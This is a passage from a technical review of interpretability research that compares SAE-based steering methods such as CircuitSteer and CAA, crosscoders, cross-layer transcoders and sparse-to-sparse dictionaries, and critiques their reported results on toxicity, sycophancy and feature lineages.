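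| Task | Gemma: CircuitSteer | Gemma: best alternative | Llama: CircuitSteer | Llama: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations | 0.113 | 0.119 | 0.128 | 0.125 |
| Toxic comments | 0.072 | 0.027 | 0.034 | 0.077 |
| Anger | 0.135 | 0.230 | 0.091 | 0.147 |
| Sycophancy | 0.057 | none accepted | 0.156 | 0.356 |

CircuitSteer had the largest reduction in only three of the eight cases, but it was the only method with an acceptable result in all eight. Its reduction was statistically significant in every case except toxic comments on Llama. The method also worked on the much larger Qwen3.5-27B with the same discovery thresholds, where it reduced toxicity more than a multi-layer alternative at three of four steering strengths, with perplexity close to normal. Its main advantage is therefore reliability, and another method might work better for a single behaviour.

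### The matched-layer control

To check whether CircuitSteer works only because it intervenes at several layers, Saadatinia and colleagues applied Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) at the same layers. CAA uses the difference between average activations on the two sets of prompts and needs no SAE. It reduced Gemma's toxic continuations more than CircuitSteer did (0.232 compared with 0.113), but its perplexity was acceptable at only two of the seven values of $\lambda$, while CircuitSteer's was acceptable at all seven. On sycophancy, the only acceptable value for CAA was zero.

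The number of acceptable $\lambda$ values depends partly on the length of the vectors. A difference between average activations can be much longer than an average of unit vectors, so the same $\lambda$ may change the activations far more. Testing more closely spaced values near zero might have given CAA more acceptable results.

A second test varied the number of layers at $\lambda=-3$. On Gemma, increasing the number of layers from one to four raised CircuitSteer's reduction in toxicity from 0.040 to 0.086, and normalized perplexity stayed below 1. CAA's reduction was 0.101 for every number of layers tested, while its normalized perplexity rose from 1.31 to 6.37. Saadatinia and colleagues conclude that extra layers help only when the interventions are geometrically aligned. But CAA's constant reduction suggests that it had already removed nearly all the toxicity at one layer, so more layers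 could add little.

The control shows that adding layers doesn't automatically help. It doesn't isolate the effect of alignment, though, because CAA also differs from CircuitSteer in using no SAE features and probably in steering strength. A direct test would remove the alignment condition and keep everything else the same.

### Is every component necessary?

Saadatinia and colleagues ran that test along with three others, each at a fixed $\lambda$, and concluded that learned features, alignment and multiple layers are all necessary. The table gives the reduction in each behaviour, with normalized perplexity in brackets. A dash means the perplexity was unacceptable.

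| Version | Gemma toxicity | Gemma sycophancy | Llama toxicity | Llama sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.075 (1.06) | 0.054 (1.04) | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.128 (1.49) |
| No alignment condition | 0.088 (0.97) | – | 0.073 (0.11) | 0.093 (1.34) |
| Only opposed directions | 0.046 (0.96) | – | 0.024 (1.04) | 0.043 (1.25) |
| Random projection instead of an SAE | 0.062 (1.01) | – | – | – |
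| One layer | 0.057 (0.94) | – | 0.090 (0.12) | 0.193 (1.04) |

These results don't support the general claim. On Gemma toxicity, dropping the alignment condition gave a larger reduction than the full method, with slightly lower perplexity. A random projection achieved more than four fifths of the full method's reduction. On Llama sycophancy, steering a single layer worked much better than the full method and kept perplexity close to normal. On Llama toxicity, steering one layer worked exactly as well as steering all the layers.

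Some of these differences are probably noise. The confidence bound reported for Gemma toxicity implies a standard error of about 0.04, far more than the gap between 0.075 and 0.088. The full method also scored 0.086 at the same $\lambda$ in the test that varied the number of layers. So alignment probably doesn't hurt on this task, but there is no sign that it helps. For Llama sycophancy, the standard error is about 0.01, so the advantage of a single layer (0.193 compared with 0.128) is unlikely to be noise.

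The same precision makes the benefit of alignment on Llama sycophancy fairly convincing, at 0.128 with the alignment condition and 0.093 without it. The strongest evidence for the full method comes from Gemma sycophancy, where every simplified version made the perplexity unacceptable, although a smaller $\lambda$ might have kept it acceptable for some of them.

The Llama toxicity results have a different problem, because a normalized perplexity of 0.12 means that the steered text is far easier to predict than the unsteered text. If perplexity was 20 without steering, it would now be 2.4, as if the model were choosing between two or three equally likely tokens at each step. Repetitive text can be this predictable. Saadatinia and colleagues treat values near zero as a sign of collapse, but they can rarely detect it with their lower limit of 0.01. Perplexity is never below 1, so the ratio can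 fall below 0.01 only if the original perplexity was above 100.

A few very strange unsteered texts could have inflated the original average, so low ratios don't necessarily mean that the steered text was bad. A separate language-model judge rated output from both models, and CircuitSteer's generally kept its fluency better than CAA's. Reporting a direct measure of repetition next to each reduction would show whether the low ratios reflect bad text.

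### Why combined effects are hard to predict

Choosing features one at a time works best if their effects add up. In *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, Ma, Mei and Sala (2026) tested this by intervening on many combinations of features and measuring the result. They compared a model that adds up the features' individual effects with one that also includes a term for every pair. Suppose two features each raise a score by 2 but together raise it by only 3. The additive model predicts 4, and the pairwise model can correct this with a term of −1. For 16 features, the additive model has 17 coefficients and the pairwise model has 137.

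For features already active at one layer, the sum of their individual effects predicted the effect of removing them together very well. Across 18 combinations of model and task, the average rank correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.978, and adding pairwise terms raised it to 0.996.

The effects of steering were much less predictable than those of removal. Ma and colleagues tested 1,024 combinations of 16 published steering features on Llama 3.1 8B and measured the effect on 1,400 exam questions. The additive model had a rank correlation of 0.587 and left about 64% of the variance unexplained, while the pairwise model reached 0.779 and left 39% unexplained. The tasks differ, so the comparison with removal isn't exact, but the result is consistent with steering pushing the model further from its normal range, where its responses are less linear.

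A schedule that divides one strength among a lineage's features does not account for such interactions, which may matter more for interventions near the start of the model. In eight of nine comparisons between early and late layers, Ma and colleagues found that individual effects explained less of the result at the early layer, where more computation remains.

### What the links themselves contribute

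The particular edges in a CircuitSteer graph seem to matter little for toxicity. When Saadatinia and colleagues replaced the contrasting prompts with general web text, the new set of edges overlapped the original by only 7%. The new steering vectors still had an average cosine of 0.60 with the old ones, and toxicity still fell by 0.118, compared with 0.167 before. If the method had found a specific pathway for toxicity, changing nearly all of its edges should have weakened the effect more. For sycophancy, the same replacement removed the effect, probably because web text doesn't share the sycophancy prompts' multiple-choice format and so makes a poor contrast.

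Steering with similar directions can also help without any link between layers. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) replaced some of the features chosen for steering with close neighbours from the same SAE, keeping the total number fixed. On Gemma 2 2B, success rates rose in all 12 combinations of task and selection method, by about one percentage point on average. One concept is often spread over several similar features, and a selection based on activity can miss some of them. A flow graph may help for the same reason, by collecting similar directions, even if it misrepresents how the concept develops across layers.

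Steering with more features does not reliably work better. When Liu and colleagues increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or declined. In CircuitSteer, increasing the number of edges from 30 to 179 raised the reduction in toxicity only from 0.229 to 0.244, while median perplexity rose from 36 to 45. So the number of features alone is unlikely to explain all of the gains from flow graphs, but the number of layers and the total steering strength could still explain much of them.

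The strongest evidence that the links help with steering comes from sycophancy, where requiring aligned directions improved the results on both models. This supports only a loose filter across widely spaced layers, and on Llama, steering a single layer worked even better. In Laptev and colleagues' experiments, the links suggested features at layers the researchers hadn't considered, but no comparison shows that those features steer better than others with similar descriptions.

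An experiment to separate these explanations would compare sets of features with the same number of features at each layer and the same total steering strength. One set would follow the lineage, another would come from a search of the descriptions, and a third would contain features that are active on the right prompts but have no close match at neighbouring layers. If the lineage steered best at equal coherence, its links would explain the advantage.

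## Dictionaries trained so that adjacent layers correspond

Flow graphs and CircuitSteer both look for links between features after the SAEs have been trained. Researchers usually train SAEs one layer at a time, so nothing in training pushes neighbouring dictionaries to divide up the residual stream in the same way. An alternative is to train the dictionaries so that features in adjacent layers correspond.

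### One feature for several layers

A crosscoder avoids matching by using one dictionary for many layers. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, described the basic design. It reads the vectors of all the layers together and reconstructs each of them:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{\ell}W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{enc}}h_\ell+b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat h_\ell=W^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}z+b^{\ell}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

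In a crosscoder, a feature has one activation per token but a separate decoder direction at every layer. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still drifted substantially, even between layers where the feature stayed strong. A cosine cut-off can therefore end a lineage even though the crosscoder's feature continues.

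Crosscoder features may depend on fewer layers than their weights suggest. In *fmxcoders*, Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026) trained crosscoders on eight layers and hid one layer at a time from the encoder. They divided the sum of the changes in a feature's activation by the largest change, so a feature that depends equally on all eight layers scores 8 and one that depends on a single layer scores 1. Features scored about 2 on average, but the same calculation on the lengths of their decoder vectors gave more than 7.

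Their remedy ties the weights of different layers together and hides random layers during training. On Pythia-410M, this doubled the average dependence score, but hiding layers during training rewards almost exactly what that score measures. In a separate test that used single features to classify text, tying the weights alone raised the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy) from 47.4 to 74.3. Hiding layers as well lowered it to 68.1, so features that depend on more layers are not necessarily more useful.

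A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) replaces the model's MLPs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) used CLTs to build attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing*. When their largest CLT for an 18-layer model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. They warned that the replacement may use different mechanisms from the original model.

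One reason to expect this is the training penalty, which depends on the norm of a feature's concatenated decoder vectors. A feature that writes equally strongly to nine layers therefore adds at most about three times the penalty of a feature that writes to one, while nine separate features would add nine times the penalty. If A produces B and B then produces C, a CLT can use fewer features by letting A write both B and C directly. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this shortcut in a toy model whose true computation is known, and reports preliminary signs of it in real language models.

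*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for Qwen3-8B distribute 360 active features freely over 36 layers. The CLT used 13.8 features per token at layer 3 but only 0.9 at the last layer, where earlier features supplied part of the output. Reusing earlier features in this way is efficient, but it removes the intermediate stages that a lineage is supposed to show.

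### Predicting the next layer's features

In November 2026, Kaneko and colleagues proposed sparse-to-sparse learning (S2S), which keeps a separate dictionary at each layer and trains its features to predict the features of the next. The encoder at layer $t$ reads the vector $h_t$ entering the layer and keeps the $K$ largest scores. The decoder then predicts the vector leaving the layer:

$$z_t=\mathrm{TopK}(W^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}}h_t+b^{t}_{\mathrm{enc}}),\qquad \hat h_{t+1}=W^{t}_{\mathrm{dec}}z_t+b^{t}_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

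The encoder takes only one token's vector as input, which doesn't include what attention will bring in from other tokens. The links therefore describe, at best, how features develop within a token.

Training has two phases. The first keeps 64 features active and reduces the squared distance between $\hat h_{t+1}$ and the real $h_{t+1}$. The last layer has no layer after it, so its dictionary is trained to reproduce the model's output probabilities instead.

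The second phase keeps only 32 features active and works backwards from the last layer. Once the dictionary at layer $t+1$ is finished, its weights stay fixed, and its encoder reads both the real vector and the one predicted from layer $t$. Training then adjusts the dictionary at layer $t$ to reduce the difference between the two sets of activations:

$$\mathcal L_t=\lVert \hat z_{t+1}-z_{t+1}\rVert^2,\qquad \hat z_{t+1}=\mathrm{TopK}(W^{t+1}_{\mathrm{enc}}\hat h_{t+1}+b^{t+1}_{\mathrm{enc}})$$

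Suppose the next encoder keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the real vector gives three features scores of 5, 3 and 1. The target is then $(5,\,3,\,0)$. A prediction with scores of 4.5, 2.6 and 2.5 becomes $(4.5,\,2.6,\,0)$, for a loss of 0.41. If the second score were 2.4, the third feature would displace the second, giving $(4.5,\,0,\,2.5)$ and a loss of 15.5. The objective therefore heavily penalizes predicting the wrong active features, a mistake that barely affects an ordinary reconstruction error.

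### How concentrated the links are

Kaneko and colleagues compared S2S with seven alternatives on eight models with 124 million to about 2 billion parameters. They measured the coupling between feature $i$ at one layer and feature $j$ at the next as the dot product of $i$'s decoder direction and $j$'s encoder vector. They calculated the share of each feature's total absolute coupling that went to its five strongest successors. The table gives results for GPT-2 Small. A feature coupled equally to 16 successors and to no others would have an effective number of successors of 16. The last column shows how much of the variance in the next layer's raw scores a linear model could predict.

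| Method | Share on five strongest successors | Effective number of successors | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared encoder | 0.185 | 56.3 | 0.270 |
| Ordinary SAE | 0.206 | 51.2 | 0.294 |
| Transcoder | 0.268 | 35.4 | 0.333 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.298 | 31.2 | 0.327 |
| CLT | 0.315 | 28.4 | 0.370 |
| Crosscoder | 0.345 | 25.6 | 0.394 |
| S2S | 0.495 | 16.2 | 0.543 |

S2S had the most concentrated links on all eight models. Part of its lead over ordinary SAEs arises because an S2S decoder predicts the vector after the layer. Its couplings can therefore include what the layer adds, while an SAE's couplings include only what passes through unchanged. This difference can't explain the lead over transcoders, which also predict the layer's output.

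The percentages look too high given the geometry of the dictionaries. GPT-2 Small's dictionaries have 12,288 features in 768 dimensions, where two unrelated directions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.029. If the encoder vectors had similar lengths and mostly unrelated directions, their absolute cosines with a given feature would sum to about 350, and even five perfectly aligned successors would make up only 1.4% of the total. Shares of 20% or 50% would require most encoder vectors to be very short, or a calculation that leaves out most of the small overlaps. The ranking of the methods is therefore more reliable than the percentages.

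The shared encoder came last on every correspondence measure. It applies the same encoder weights at every layer, so feature 500 has the same encoder vector throughout the model. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) uses a related design, where a router chooses one layer's vector for a common SAE. Kaneko and colleagues suggest that a shared encoder has to compromise between layers with different requirements. The drift that Lindsey and colleagues observed would force this compromise, because a fixed encoder vector can't match a direction that changes across layers.

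Sharing one dictionary across layers doesn't always worsen reconstruction. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* reports that one SAE for all layers had reconstruction errors comparable to those of separate SAEs. But on a single token, its features were usually active at only one layer, so the shared index didn't make it possible to follow a feature continuously across layers.

### Links in the model or in the training

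S2S trains each layer's features to predict the next layer's, so it should do well on measures of how closely adjacent layers correspond. Kaneko and colleagues acknowledge this and say that these measures alone can't establish that the features are interpretable.

Their own controls show how serious the problem could be. In one, they replaced the route through $\hat h_{t+1}$ with a freely trained matrix that maps one set of features directly to the next. The table gives averages over the eight models. Output divergence is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's normal next-token probabilities and those it produces after the replacement, so lower is better.

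| Version | Share on five strongest successors | Predictability | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's vector, unchanged | – | 0.323 | 0.208 |
| Free matrix between features | 0.766 | 0.309 | 0.185 |
| S2S | 0.537 | 0.587 | 0.048 |

The free matrix produced the most concentrated links, but its features predicted the next layer's scores no better than copying the previous vector did. Concentrated weights are therefore easy to obtain and are weak evidence. S2S did much better on the other two measures, so its results don't come only from the similarity of neighbouring vectors.

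Another control shows that extra training doesn't explain the result. On GPT-2 Large, Kaneko and colleagues continued training from the same first phase, with the same number of updates and the same sparsity, but kept the full vector as the prediction target. The share on the five strongest successors was 0.314, compared with 0.545 for S2S. The S2S features left 14.2% of the next vector's variance unexplained, compared with 13.7% for the control, so S2S made the links clearer with little loss of accuracy.

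This disadvantage may be small for one of two reasons. S2S may have found features that the model passes from layer to layer. Alternatively, many dictionaries may describe a layer about equally well, and S2S may select one that resembles its neighbour. The differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds suggest that such alternatives exist. The selected dictionary needn't be wrong, but its links would partly reflect how it was selected. The second phase may also discard features that do little to predict the next layer's 32 active features. A concept that the model soon erases could then disappear from the dictionary, making the remaining lineages look more continuous than the model's computation is.

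Training the same dictionaries on a model with random weights would help to distinguish between these readings. If S2S links were nearly as concentrated in that model, they would be weak evidence of what a trained model has learned. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* includes such a test for a related method, which trains one SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output while penalising large derivatives between their features. The penalty made the connections sparser, and much more so in a trained model than in one with random weights, so the objective alone couldn't account for the result.

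### Ablation and steering

Kaneko and colleagues treat ablation and steering as their main independent evidence. The closest competitor was the end-to-end SAE, which is also trained to preserve the model's output. Averaged over the eight models, output divergence was 0.048 for S2S and 0.052 for end-to-end SAEs. Removing the most active features, one to eight at a time, increased the divergence by 0.216 for S2S and 0.185 for end-to-end SAEs. End-to-end SAEs did better in two cases, with a lower divergence on Pythia-410M and a larger ablation effect on Pythia-160M.

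Kaneko and colleagues also compared the most active features in GPT-2 Large with other active features matched for strength, to control for the amount of activation removed. Removing the most active features had 1.52 times the effect of removing the matched ones for S2S and 1.37 times for end-to-end SAEs.

The steering experiments took the difference between average feature activations on positive and negative sentences, or on correct and incorrect answers, and added it at every layer. Each method's steering strength was chosen to change the next-token probabilities by the same amount, a KL divergence of 0.05 per token. S2S had the largest effect in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and its lead over every alternative was statistically significant in 12. The exception was sentiment on Pythia-160M, where end-to-end SAEs shifted the probability of a positive rating by 0.158 and S2S by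 0.152.

On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, S2S raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy by 55 percentage points, compared with 47 for end-to-end SAEs and 33 for ordinary SAEs. These gains are very large for a small change in probabilities. The steering vector came from other questions in the same benchmark, so it may partly capture how the benchmark words its correct answers.

The order in which the second phase trained the layers also mattered. On GPT-2 Large, the average shift in sentiment was 0.197 when training ran from the last layer to the first, 0.174 from first to last, and 0.160 in random order. This supports the idea that later features make useful targets for earlier ones.

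But neither experiment tests an individual link. The ablations remove features at one layer and measure the effect on the output, and the steering vectors come from each layer's own activations, without following any feature to its successor. The results show that S2S produces useful features, but those features could be useful even if the links were inaccurate.

### Following features through GPT-2 Large

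The most direct evidence about lineages comes from 20 chains in GPT-2 Large, which follow each feature to its strongest successor over four steps. The strongest successor's average share of the coupling was 0.28 at the first step and 0.24 at the fourth, compared with 0.17 and 0.15 for end-to-end SAEs. Individual examples behaved in different ways:

- **Persisting:** a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17, with shares of 0.31, 0.29 and 0.27.
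- **Splitting:** a feature for speech led to one for what someone said (0.22) and one for who said it (0.18).
- **Merging:** features for attributing statements led to a common successor, with shares of 0.19 and 0.21.
- **Fading:** the strongest successor of a feature for local syntax fell from a share of 0.17 to 0.07.

A flow graph should be able to show these patterns, and the fading chain suggests that S2S doesn't force every feature to continue. But unlike the cosine similarity used in a flow graph, the measure ignores signs, so a feature's "successor" could be one it suppresses.

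Kaneko and colleagues also checked whether links preserve meaning. One language model described 50 features at layer 17 and their strongest successors. Another, not told which method had produced each pair, judged whether the pair expressed the same concept. The judge accepted 72% of S2S pairs, 48% of end-to-end SAE pairs and 2% of random S2S pairs. The random pairs are a control, and their low rate shows that the judge seldom accepted unrelated features. But the test covers only a single step, so it doesn't show how often a whole chain keeps its meaning.

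Clearer links also require training new dictionaries for every model, while a flow graph can use public SAEs that already have descriptions. For Gemma 2 2B, S2S training took 12.3 hours on one GPU, compared with 8.2 for ordinary SAEs and 50 for end-to-end SAEs. The extra training time over ordinary SAEs is modest for a group that would train its own SAEs anyway.

Kaneko and colleagues have not causally traced any feature through every layer. Researchers could run a shorter trace by subtracting the praise feature's contribution from the vector leaving layer 14 and measuring the feature's successors at layers 16 and 17, where the coupling alone doesn't determine the effect.
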